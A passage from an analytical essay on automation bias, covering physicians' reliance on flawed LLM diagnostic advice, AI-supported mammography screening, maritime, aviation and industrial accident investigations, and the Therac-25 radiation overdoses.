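*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

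The group with the planted errors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the other group. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 76.1 per cent of cases in the group with the planted errors, compared with 90.5 per cent in the other group.

The damage from each wrong recommendation was probably much larger than 14 points. Only half the cases contained an error, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of the physicians consulted the model. If the errors affected nothing else, the loss where a physician actually read a wrong recommendation was about

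14 / (0.5 × 0.7) = 40 points.

The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show that the course was useless. It also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may reflect how much good advice helped one group rather than how much bad advice hurt the other. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports on a study of 223 health professionals that did measure accuracy without AI. Wrong AI advice made them less accurate than people working unaided.

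Physicians can also give a language model too little weight. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent. Physicians with access to it must have ignored, misread or never obtained a good deal of correct advice, though the trial didn't establish which. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved performance on patient-care tasks. Together with the Pakistani result, this looks more like difficulty in telling good advice from bad than a general tendency to trust too much.

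Specialists may gain less than others from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but didn't improve the specialists' results. This resembles the mammography finding that prompts mainly helped weaker readers. In the blood disease study, biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

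It is also unclear how much of the problem is specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy about equally in both cases. "Automation bias" in these trials may therefore be mostly the ordinary habit of taking advice from a source that seems competent. Hospitals should still worry about it, because one AI system can give the same bad advice to thousands of doctors, far more than a mistaken colleague would reach.

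In a follow-up trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether cues could help physicians tell good recommendations from bad. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was averaged across three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

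This result is useful, but the lights gave physicians a second opinion from other models as well as a reminder to think, so a physician could have improved simply by obeying them. The method should also work best on errors like those in the trial, which people had inserted into one model's answer and the other models were unlikely to share. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, other models may well make the same one, and the light would then be green.

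### How AI can help on average and still cause complacency

AI has done well under realistic conditions in Swedish breast screening. Researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* explains that in the AI group, software sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

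Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), the trial's final analysis, counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate should have been higher with AI if it had made radiologists so careless that it did more harm than good. The difference could be chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI was not worse by more than a set margin. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and specificity was the same in both groups.

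MASAI is better evidence about the value of AI in screening than any of the reader experiments, because the radiologists' decisions affected real patients. But it didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

MASAI also provides little evidence about complacency, because it measured the combined effect of the AI's help and any errors the AI induced. The following split of 1,000 cancers shows how both could be present. The totals match MASAI's sensitivities, but the rows above them are invented, except for the proportional loss on unmarked cancers, which comes from Chen's study.

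| | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI marks | 900 | 698 | 783 |
| Cancers the AI misses | 100 | 40 | 22 |
| Total | 1,000 | 738 | 805 |

In this example, AI leads to 67 more detections overall, although radiologists find barely half as many of the cancers the AI misses as they would have found without it. A health service should adopt the system, but it should also try to catch the 18 cancers that radiologists miss because they are less vigilant, which would bring total detections to 823.

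Researchers could look for such a loss in a trial like MASAI by running the same software on the mammograms from the group without AI. They could compare how often radiologists in each group found the cancers that the software failed to mark. Lower vigilance might not be the only cause of a difference, since a single radiologist read many of the mammograms in the AI group. But a large difference on unmarked cancers, with little or none on marked ones, would suggest that radiologists were relying on the marks.

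Individual radiologists would struggle to notice the loss themselves. MASAI's AI group had about eight cancers per 1,000 women, counting interval cancers. If software misses one in ten, a radiologist sees an unmarked cancer about once in 1,250 mammograms. If he overlooks it, he may not find out for two years, or ever. In the meantime, his record with the software looks excellent. The feedback loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model should be strongest in this situation, because failures are rare and hidden.

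Whole hospitals can also fail to notice a tool's errors. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that in a test on 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one alert at a time and could not work out these rates.

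### Changing the order of work

One remedy is to have doctors form their own opinion before they see the computer's marks. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared two ways of showing CAD marks to people searching mammograms in which cancers were rare. The marks appeared either together with the image or only after people had searched it. Searching first reduced missed cancers overall and didn't increase false alarms.

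The researchers in the British trial and in Alberdi's experiment also told readers to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the prompts. Yet those with prompts seem to have missed cancers that others found. The results probably differed from Kunar's because Kunar's participants couldn't see the marks until they had searched, whereas Alberdi's readers had a printout with the prompts beside them. An instruction to look first depends on readers' diligence, which the prompts may reduce.

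Kunar also tested a version in which participants saw the computer's marks only if they asked for them. This worked less well, and few participants asked. Such a system would protect people from wrong marks largely by showing them fewer marks of any kind, including correct ones.

Designers can also change what the computer displays. Marks on an image attract the eye and cover some of the tissue, so Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced them with a written message beside the mammogram and varied how certain it sounded. Changes to the message affected how well people detected cancers. Chen's team suggests that vendors prioritize reducing the number of cancers the software misses, since readers may dismiss false marks. But more sensitive software usually adds marks, and the team warns against that because reading times rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to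 34 for those with four or more.

Having the AI explain its answers is a popular proposal, but it has less support. Sánchez warns that an explanation generated after the fact may not reflect how the system reached its answer, and may raise a doctor's trust without helping the doctor spot errors. Dratsch suggested showing the system's confidence and making doctors feel accountable for their decisions, but his experiment didn't test either idea.

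Searching first has another advantage if the software stores the doctor's initial answer, because the hospital then has a continuous record of how well each doctor reads without help and how often the AI changes the doctor's mind for better or worse. Sánchez proposes studying both unassisted competence and rates of disagreement as safety measures. With such records, a clinic could have noticed a fall like the Polish one within months, though it would still have had to find the cause.

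Asking radiologists to commit to an opinion before the AI's marks appear takes time, but it needn't cancel the savings from AI. In MASAI, a radiologist still read every mammogram, and the AI's sorting saved work by sending many of them to one reader instead of two. Having that reader commit to an opinion first would add some seconds to each case, much less time than a second reading would take.

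## Accident investigations in aviation, shipping and industrial plants

Accident investigators study experts at work, with real losses at stake and no researcher planting the faults. They can often reconstruct, minute by minute, what a machine was doing while its operators believed it was doing something else. They have a harder time telling whether the operators checked too little or had instruments that would have misled even a careful person.

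### A cruise ship 17 miles off course

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the error to the GPS antenna cable, which began to come loose about 52 minutes after the ship left port (*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, 1997).

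Without satellite data, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. These estimates did not include drift from wind or current. The autopilot used them to steer along the planned track, so the map display on the bridge showed the ship exactly on that track while the wind and sea pushed it west-south-west.

The autopilot did have an alarm for bad position data. It calculated its own dead-reckoned position, *A*, compared it with the receiver's position, *G*, and sounded the alarm if

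|*G* − *A*| > 200 metres.

This worked as long as *G* came from satellites. Once the receiver also switched to dead reckoning, using the same compass and speed log, *G* and *A* contained the same error, so the difference between them stayed close to zero however far the ship drifted.

Earlier losses of signal had been obvious because the radar map jumped about and the alarm usually sounded. The NTSB thought this had led the crew to rely on the alarm instead of watching the receiver's status display. They had learned from those failures to expect a warning, much as the students in Manzey's experiment who had seen false diagnoses still trusted the aid when it was silent.

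The receiver gave a one-second series of chirps when it lost the satellites, then showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The watch officers knew what the letters meant and read coordinates off that screen every hour to plot the ship's position, but none of them noticed the letters. The installer had not connected the receiver to an external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot did not check for that mark, because its designers expected a receiver without satellite data to send blank fields.

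Every position they plotted on the chart each hour came from the same faulty source as the map display, so the two were bound to agree and the plotting could not reveal the error.

The ship had a second receiver, Loran-C, which used radio signals from land and showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 5 and 6 o'clock that evening and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe because, if the drift was fairly steady, the ship was already about 14 miles off course. He also remembered the Loran-C position as south-east of the GPS position, when it should have been to the west. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the receivers. The chief officer may have sincerely remembered a check he usually made, like the pilots who recalled signs of an engine fire that were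 never there.

Moray and Inagaki's point that a sensible person seldom checks a reliable machine does little to excuse these officers. If comparing the receivers once every four-hour watch takes a minute, and a minute of an officer's time costs $1, the check costs $2,190 a year. At $7 million per grounding, it would pay for itself if it prevented one such accident in about 3,200 years, even ignoring the danger to passengers.

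In the last few hours, the officers also had evidence from outside the ship. The chief officer was looking for a buoy that marked the entrance to the traffic lanes, and a radar target appeared when and where he expected it. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it. The target was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he wanted. He told the master they had passed the buoy, without mentioning that he had identified it only by radar.

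The second officer, who took over at 8 o'clock, never found the next buoy. He told the master he had seen it, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged each report but took no action. A shallow-water alarm might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at its harbour setting of zero.

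The NTSB gave a probable cause in four parts: the officers' over-reliance on the automation, the company's failure to train them adequately, faults in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. I think bad instrumentation better explains what happened for most of the voyage, because an officer at the main console had no sign of trouble and the alarm he relied on could not sound. Automation bias explains more of the last two hours, when the second officer had several pieces of contrary evidence but trusted the display instead.

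The officers were experienced sailors, and the master had been at sea for 32 years, but none of them had served on a ship with this kind of integrated bridge. The second officer had learned to use it in three weeks of on-the-job training, without a formal test, and probably had little practice handling its failures. The manufacturer warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. It suggested automating the supervision as well, but someone would still have to notice when the automatic supervisor failed.

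### Three airliners in the wrong mode

Air Inter Flight 148 was an Airbus A320 that hit a mountain near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Its autopilot could descend either at a chosen angle or at a chosen rate, and the pilots used the same knob to set both. They probably wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute. The panel displayed these settings as "-3.3" and "-33". At a ground speed of 150 knots, or about 15,200 feet per minute, the intended rate of descent would have been

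15,200 × tan 3.3° ≈ 880 feet per minute.

The aircraft was therefore descending nearly four times as fast as it should have been. The altimeter and vertical speed indicator showed this, but the pilots were busy lining up with the runway, and the aircraft had no ground-proximity alarm. The French investigators could not establish exactly what had gone wrong, but they considered confusion between the two modes a likely explanation.

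Gawron repeats a writer's claim that this crash is an example of pilots relying too much on automation. That diagnosis seems weak, because the fatal descent lasted only about a minute and the panel's display made two very different commands look alike. Better monitoring could have saved the aircraft, but the display explains more about how it got into danger.

Complacency explains even less about China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300 that crashed at Nagoya on 26 April 1994. During the landing, the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft abandon the landing and climb. The captain noticed and told him to cancel it, but the mode stayed on and they kept trying to land. The autopilot, engaged in that mode, adjusted the tail to raise the nose while the first officer pushed the control column forward to lower it. The aircraft eventually pitched up steeply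 and stalled, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

The mode display and the force needed on the column both showed that the autopilot was counteracting the pilots' inputs. The pilots knew about the go-around mode, but apparently didn't understand how it was moving the tail or how to get out of it. The Japanese investigators criticised the crew's handling and understanding of the system. They also noted that Airbus had recommended a modification that would have let pilots disconnect the autopilot in this mode by pushing hard on the column. The airline had not yet installed it. These pilots were already trying to override the autopilot, so telling them to trust it less would not have helped.

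The crew of Asiana Flight 214 trusted the automation too much. Their Boeing 777 hit a seawall at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and three of the 291 passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The captain at the controls was an experienced pilot but still training on the 777.

SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*, which reproduces the NTSB's summary, explains that the aircraft began its final approach slightly too high. The crew then accepted an instruction to maintain 180 knots until 5 miles from the runway, and mismanaged the descent. While trying to lose height, the captain selected a mode that made the aircraft start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle in a mode that no longer controlled speed, though the crew believed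 it still did.

The airspeed display showed the aircraft slowing, which contradicted that belief. The Flight Safety Foundation describes other indications as deceptive at the point where crews typically judge an approach, but the thrust levers were at idle and the aircraft was descending too fast. By the time the crew decided to abandon the landing, the aircraft could no longer climb away.

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed the mismanaged descent, the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to go around. It named the complexity of the automated systems and Boeing's inadequate description of them as contributing factors. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) quotes Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, as saying that the crew over-relied on automation without fully understanding how its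 parts interacted.

Complacency fits this accident better than the other two, because pilots are supposed to watch their speed on any landing, whatever the autothrottle is doing. But these pilots' trust in the autothrottle would have been reasonable in most other modes, so in Lee and See's terms it lacked specificity. The NTSB (2014) addressed 15 of its 27 recommendations to the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and only four to the airline, so it evidently did not see the accident as a problem with one crew.

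### A valve light and a tank gauge

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened automatically, as intended, but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A control panel light had gone out when the system sent the command to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

The light showed only the command. Once the system had sent it, the light would be off whether the valve had closed or stuck, so

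P(light off | valve closed) = P(light off | valve stuck) = 1.

Looking at the light more often would have made no difference, because an observation that is equally likely in both cases can't help to distinguish them.

Other instruments showed signs of the leak. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, and pressure rose in the tank that collected the escaping water. But the operators expected a hot pipe because they knew the valve had leaked before the accident, and the tank's gauges were behind the main panel. Another gauge made the cooling system appear too full. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling it, so they reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes.

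The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that the operators' actions had turned a minor malfunction into a serious accident. It also blamed their training, confusing procedures, poor control room design, and the industry's failure to act on a similar event at another plant. The operators were overloaded and misinformed, so calling them complacent would be misleading. The wider assumption that nuclear plants were already safe enough, which the commission also criticized, comes closer to complacency.

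On 11 December 2005, a gauge stuck while a tank was filling with petrol at the Buncefield oil depot north of London. The control room showed a steady level as the tank filled and overflowed. The vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people but killing no one. The control room alarms relied on the stuck gauge, so they did not sound. The Royal Majesty's alarm had also failed to sound, because it compared two positions with the same error.

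A separate switch should have stopped the flow when the petrol reached a very high level. It had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but nobody had fitted one. British investigators found that the people who installed and maintained the switch did not understand what the padlock was for.

The staff could in principle have noticed the fault, because the level in a tank can't stay constant while petrol flows in and none flows out. The gauge was also known to be unreliable. It had stuck 14 times in a little over three months, a rate of about 50 times a year. If it always stuck during filling and nobody noticed, the depot could expect an overflow about every two years, even if the switch failed only once in 100 attempts.

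The depot's managers had seen the gauge fail repeatedly, so they had less excuse for relying on it than an operator whose machine had never failed. Perhaps they thought the switch would protect them. The investigators criticised poor maintenance and management at the site, which was under pressure from a growing volume of fuel. The control room had no warning that night because the instruments were faulty, and they had been left that way through a kind of organisational complacency.

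### Patterns across many events

These six accidents show several ways people can misunderstand a machine, but not how common each is. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) covers more events. The working group advised the FAA and brought together regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots and researchers to study the systems that control an aircraft's path and speed.

The group reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 reports from NASA's incident-reporting system. It also used data from trained observers on 9,155 ordinary flights and interviewed airlines and manufacturers. It calculated the following shares of the 26 accidents by coding the investigators' findings, and an accident could fall into several categories.

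| Factor | Share of accidents |
|---|---|
| Error in manual flying or use of the controls | Over 60% |
| Reliance on automation reduced the pilots' awareness | Over 50% |
| Pilots out of the loop and unprepared to take over | Over 50% |
| Error in selecting a mode | 27% |
| Pilots overconfident in automation | About 25% |
| Aircraft malfunction | 15% |

Overconfidence appears about half as often as being out of the loop, which supports the distinction between them, although the categories overlap. Only seven of the 26 accidents (27 per cent) involved mode-selection errors. The group chose accidents relevant to its subject and warned readers not to apply the shares to all accidents. Even if the 26 had been a random sample, the true share involving mode-selection errors could be anywhere from about 14 to 46 per cent.

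The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group also found reasons for over-reliance other than complacency. Some pilots lacked confidence in their own flying and felt safer leaving a situation to the automation. Some airlines told pilots to use automation rather than fly by hand because it was more precise and reduced their workload. A pilot who follows such a policy for years may lose the skill needed to intervene, as Bainbridge feared, even if he never freely chose to rely on the automation.

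In a 2011 Boeing survey that the group cites, only 25 per cent of pilots said they had been adequately prepared to use the equipment, and 61 per cent reported repeated difficulty completing tasks with the flight computer during their first six months on their current type of aircraft. This suggests that trust is only part of the problem, since many pilots were still learning what the system did.

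More checking didn't necessarily prevent confusion about modes. Some airlines required pilots to call out every mode change, but several told the group that they had come to emphasise the modes at the expense of the flight path. Observers' notes on ordinary flights described pilots who announced and cross-checked modes correctly but still became confused. Those who avoided confusion worked out in advance what a mode would do. These observations agree with the eye-tracking study by Sarter and her colleagues, in which pilots looked at the mode display without recognising the problem. But Sarter and Woods were members of the group, so its views aren't entirely independent of their earlier research.

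### More automation and fewer accidents

Flying became much safer during the same decades. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group said commercial aviation's accident rate was the lowest ever and credited automated systems with a significant part of the improvement. In 1998 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which helped set up the group, aimed to cut the fatality rate in American commercial aviation by 80 per cent by 2007. It reported a reduction of 83 per cent.

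Accidents involving misuse of automation can rise even when the total falls sharply. Suppose an older fleet has 100 accidents over some number of flights, five of them involving such misuse, and a newer fleet has 17 over the same number of flights, nine of them involving it. Only the 83 per cent reduction in the total is a real figure; the rest are invented. In this example, automation accidents nearly double and their share rises from 5 to 53 per cent, yet passengers are far safer in the newer fleet. A growing share of automation accidents is therefore no argument for returning to manual flight.

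Automation also explains only part of the improvement. The group's list of reasons includes more reliable engines, better training and procedures, and the sharing of safety data. Highly automated cockpits began to appear in the early 1980s, well before the team set its target, so their introduction can't explain the whole reduction after 1998. Some of the later improvement came from another kind of automation, such as systems that warn pilots about nearby terrain. An autopilot may contribute to a crew losing track of its position, whereas these systems alert the crew when that has happened.

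The long-run record therefore supports automation as part of a larger safety programme, but neither it nor the Swedish screening trial shows that complacency is harmless.

### Hindsight and the flights that landed safely

Investigators know the outcome of an accident, which makes it hard to judge what a warning sign meant at the time. About an hour and three-quarters before the Royal Majesty ran aground, fishermen radioed a cruise ship at a position about 17 miles from where the Royal Majesty's second officer thought he was. The NTSB considered it reasonable that he did not respond, partly because of that distance and partly because the call did not sound urgent. His false belief about his position also made the red lights harder to interpret, yet the NTSB held that he should have acted on them.

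The signs should arguably be treated differently, because the fishermen might have been calling another ship, while the lights were visible from his own. But he received the signs one at a time over about two hours, and an investigator sees them together, already knowing that each one pointed to the shoal.

Accident files also cover only the occasions when things went badly wrong, which can be misleading. The Asiana crew continued an approach they should have abandoned, and the NTSB counted their delay in abandoning it among the causes of the crash. On the ordinary flights observed in the working group's report, crews on an unstable approach nearly always continued it too.

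| What crews did after an unstable approach | Share |
|---|---|
| Landed safely within all limits | 87% |
| Landed safely but exceeded some limit, such as by touching down slightly long | 10% |
| Went around | 3% |

Going around was also difficult. In 98 per cent of cases, the crew exceeded some limit, for example by flying too fast for the position of the flaps. These findings don't make it wise to continue an unstable approach, because a small chance of a crash can outweigh many untidy go-arounds. But the Asiana crew's decision to continue was ordinary. Pilots who continue usually land safely, and each safe landing makes it easier to justify continuing the next time, as the feedback loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model would predict.

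To find out whether a behaviour is dangerous, a researcher has to compare how often it occurs in accidents with how often it occurs on safe flights. Aircraft malfunctions show why the comparison is needed. They were a factor in 15 per cent of the accidents, but the observers recorded them on 20 per cent of normal flights. The comparison isn't exact, because an observer could note any malfunction, while the accident figure covers only those that investigators thought had mattered. Still, most crews evidently deal with malfunctions successfully.

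There is no similar figure for complacency, because nobody knows how many ships arrived safely in 1995 even though their officers had never compared GPS with Loran-C. If nearly all officers skipped the comparison, skipping it does little to explain why the Royal Majesty ran aground and the other ships didn't, and the main difference would be the loose cable.

Investigators' choice of words can also affect which causes they assign. Gawron uses the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 near Miami as an example of distraction by another task. The NTSB cites the same crash in the Royal Majesty report as an example of pilots failing to monitor their instruments during automated flight. Both descriptions can be true, but a researcher counting causes would have to choose one or count the accident twice. The working group coded accidents from the investigators' conclusions without reanalysing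 the evidence, so any habits of wording carried over into its percentages. A label can therefore enter the statistics without anyone having tested it, which is the problem Dekker and Hollnagel raised about folk models.

Successful interventions are harder still to count. In 2005 the flight computers of a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 near Perth began using data from a sensor that the system had already identified as faulty. The crew recovered from the resulting upset, although the aircraft's manuals gave no specific instructions for it. That event was serious enough for a formal investigation, but if a pilot notices a wrong mode after five seconds and corrects it, there is usually no report. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found very few sources of data on pilots preventing or overcoming problems.

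Without that number, no one can calculate how often expert supervisors fail. If *m* is the number of dangerous problems they miss and *k* the number they catch, their miss rate is

*m* / (*m* + *k*).

Suppose for simplicity that each of the 26 accidents involved one missed problem. The accident files would look the same whether crews caught 260 similar problems over the same period, and so missed about 9 per cent, or caught 26,000 and missed 0.1 per cent.

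## The Therac-25 radiation overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects. Unlike the operators in most of the accidents above, those who ran the Therac-25 usually had no instrument that contradicted the faulty one. Writers often cite the case as an example of operators who dismissed warnings out of habit.

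The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which draws on lawsuits, letters and government records. Leveson had been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits, according to *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), a magazine article based partly on interviews with hospital physicists. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), told Rose that the 1993 paper was inaccurate in places but would not say where.

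### Two beams and one turntable

The Therac-25 produced a narrow beam of electrons. It treated shallow tumours with the electrons directly, using magnets to spread the beam over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target that gave off X-rays. A cone-shaped filter evened out the X-rays but absorbed much of their energy, so X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current as electron treatment.

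A turntable rotated either the scanning magnets or the target and filter into the beam's path. In a third position, it held a mirror, and a light showed where the beam would fall so that the operator could line up the patient. The main danger was that the machine might fire at X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong position, because nothing would then weaken or spread the beam.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had interlocks, physical devices that block the beam when the machine is in an unsafe state. It could work without its computer, which only added convenience. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of these devices and relied on software to do much of their work. One person wrote the software over several years, starting from the program for an even older model.

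### Six overdoses

A typical treatment delivered about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Physicists and AECL staff estimated the overdoses afterwards, so those figures are rough.

| Date | Hospital | Estimated dose in rads | Harm to the patient | First explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | None; AECL said it was impossible |
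| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of her cancer | Faulty switch |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Skin ulcer that needed surgery | "Cause unknown" |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis, then death | Electric shock |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 in AECL's later test | Death | Software fault |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Death | A different software fault |

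The patient in Marietta felt a red-hot sensation and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this wasn't possible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not. The patient's doctors continued to send her for treatment on the same machine.

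In Hamilton, the machine paused after five seconds and displayed "H-tilt" and "no dose". The operator pressed the P key, for "proceed", four times, and the machine paused again each time, until the fifth pause locked it. A technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. If the five attempts delivered equal doses, each gave the patient between 2,600 and 3,400 rads, so the first alone was at least 13 times a typical treatment dose.

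AECL couldn't reproduce the failure, but it suspected one of the small switches that detected the turntable's position. It modified the switches and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Yet AECL admitted in its final report on the accident that it could not be sure of the cause.

In December, a patient at Yakima developed red stripes on her hip. The staff looked for other causes and X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires didn't match the stripes. AECL sent them two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have been responsible, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

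The operator at Tyler was experienced and typed quickly. On 21 March 1986 she entered "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, moved the cursor up to correct it, and pressed return through the remaining entries. The screen showed "beam ready". When she turned on the beam, the machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She pressed P to proceed with the treatment.

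The patient had felt something like hot coffee on his back and was getting up to find help when the machine fired again. The operator couldn't see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. She learned that something was wrong when he pounded on the door.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the message. According to Leveson and Turner, one of them said the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient, and the company suggested an electrical fault instead. An independent firm found none, and the hospital resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient and got the same message. The intercom was working this time, so she heard the machine make a loud noise and rushed in. The patient was moaning for help, and he died three weeks later.

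### How fast typing caused an overdose

The physicist at Tyler, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and began his own investigation with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. Rose writes that they stayed after everyone else had left and retyped the prescription for hours. They eventually produced Malfunction 54 and found that it depended on how quickly they edited the entries. Hager had to practice before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. An AECL engineer who tried the next day couldn't reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

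The fault worked roughly as follows:

1. The operator reached the bottom of the screen with "x" entered, and the program recorded that data entry was complete.
2. One routine read the "x", loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began adjusting the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator went back up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom within those eight seconds.
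4. The routine was meant to look for such edits while it waited. Because of a programming error, it stopped looking after the first of several delays, so it missed the change.
5. Another routine, which controlled the turntable, did use the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. The program went on to the next stage with beam settings for X-rays and a turntable set for electrons. It had no check that would have caught the mismatch.

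The screen showed "e" throughout the last three steps, so rereading the prescription would not have revealed the problem. A beginner who made the correction more slowly would probably not have triggered it. The operator was fast because she had done the job many times, and in this case her skill made an accident more likely.

The Therac-20 had the same software error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses and breakers on his machine tripped as often as three times a week when new students were learning to use it, then not at all for months. After hearing about the overdoses in Tyler, he traced the trips to the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription, which triggered the error. The Therac-20's protective circuits had stopped the beam each time.

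The older machine's record was therefore misleading evidence about the software. A physicist who saw no injured patients could easily conclude that the program worked, when the hardware had been compensating for the program's errors. That conclusion became dangerous when AECL reused some of the routines in a machine without that hardware.

### A counter that went back to zero

AECL first responded to the Tyler accidents with a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape over the contacts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter didn't describe the defect or its dangers. AECL was still negotiating a fuller plan with the FDA in January 1987, when the accident at Yakima revealed an unrelated fault.

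The operator there had put the turntable in the mirror position to line up the patient. He then had to press "set", or type it at the console, to move the turntable into position for treatment. Meanwhile the program ran a set-up test several hundred times. Each run added 1 to a counter, and the program checked the turntable's position whenever the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255, so on every 256th run it returned to 0 and the program skipped the check.

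The operator gave the "set" command just as the program's counter rolled over to zero. The machine fired at full energy while the mirror was still in the beam's path. The console showed no dose and the machine paused, so he pressed P and it fired again. AECL corrected the fault by making the program set the counter to a fixed nonzero number on each run instead of adding 1.

This explanation may be incomplete. If one "set" command in 256 were dangerous, 1,000 such commands should have produced about four overdoses, and hospitals had used these machines for tens of thousands of treatments. Perhaps operators seldom used the mirror position in this way, or something else also had to go wrong.

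The causes of the earliest accidents are even less certain. Rose attributes the 1985 accidents at Hamilton and Yakima to the counter. Leveson and Turner say nobody can establish which errors caused the first three accidents, though an FDA official thought the counter had probably caused the one at Hamilton.

### What an attentive operator could have known

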